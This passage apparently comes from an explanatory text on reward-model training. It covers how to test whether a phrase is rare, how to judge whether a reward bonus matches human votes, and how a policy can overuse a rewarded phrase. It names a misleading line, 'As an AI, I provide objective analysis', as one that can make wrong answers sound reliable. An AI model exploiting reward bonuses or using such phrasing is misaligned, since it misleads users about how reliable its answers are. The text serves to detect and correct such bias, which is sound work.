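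Showing that a phrase is rare takes fewer answers than showing that its rate has halved. If 3,000 answers contain no examples, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. These calculations assume independent answers, so it is better to use 3,000 different prompts than 30 prompts with 100 answers each. The results also apply only to the policy sampled, because a training run with a different random seed could produce a different rate.

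### Preferences that people share

A repaired reward model may still give the phrase a small bonus, which the developer can accept if people prefer the phrase by about the same amount. Suppose 1,000 people each vote on a new counterfactual pair and 55% choose the version with the phrase. The margin of error is about 3 points, so any bonus from 0.08 to 0.33 is consistent with the votes, and a reward model that adds 0.25 passes. Training it further to remove the bonus would probably make it worse at predicting what people want. The model should match the votes for each main kind of prompt as well as overall.

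Even when the bonus is acceptable, the policy may use the phrase too often. At a KL weight of 0.1, a 55% preference can raise a phrase from 1% of answers to 7%. Each voter sees the phrase once, while a regular user may see it every day and grow tired of it. Asking voters to compare sets of ten answers would better show how much repetition they will tolerate. If the phrase is too frequent, a small penalty during policy training can reduce it without changing the reward model.

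The developer should remove the bonus for a misleading sentence even if most voters like it. For example, "As an AI, I provide objective analysis" could make a wrong answer sound more reliable. "I can't see the photograph" should keep its bonus when it is true and the user has asked about a photograph.
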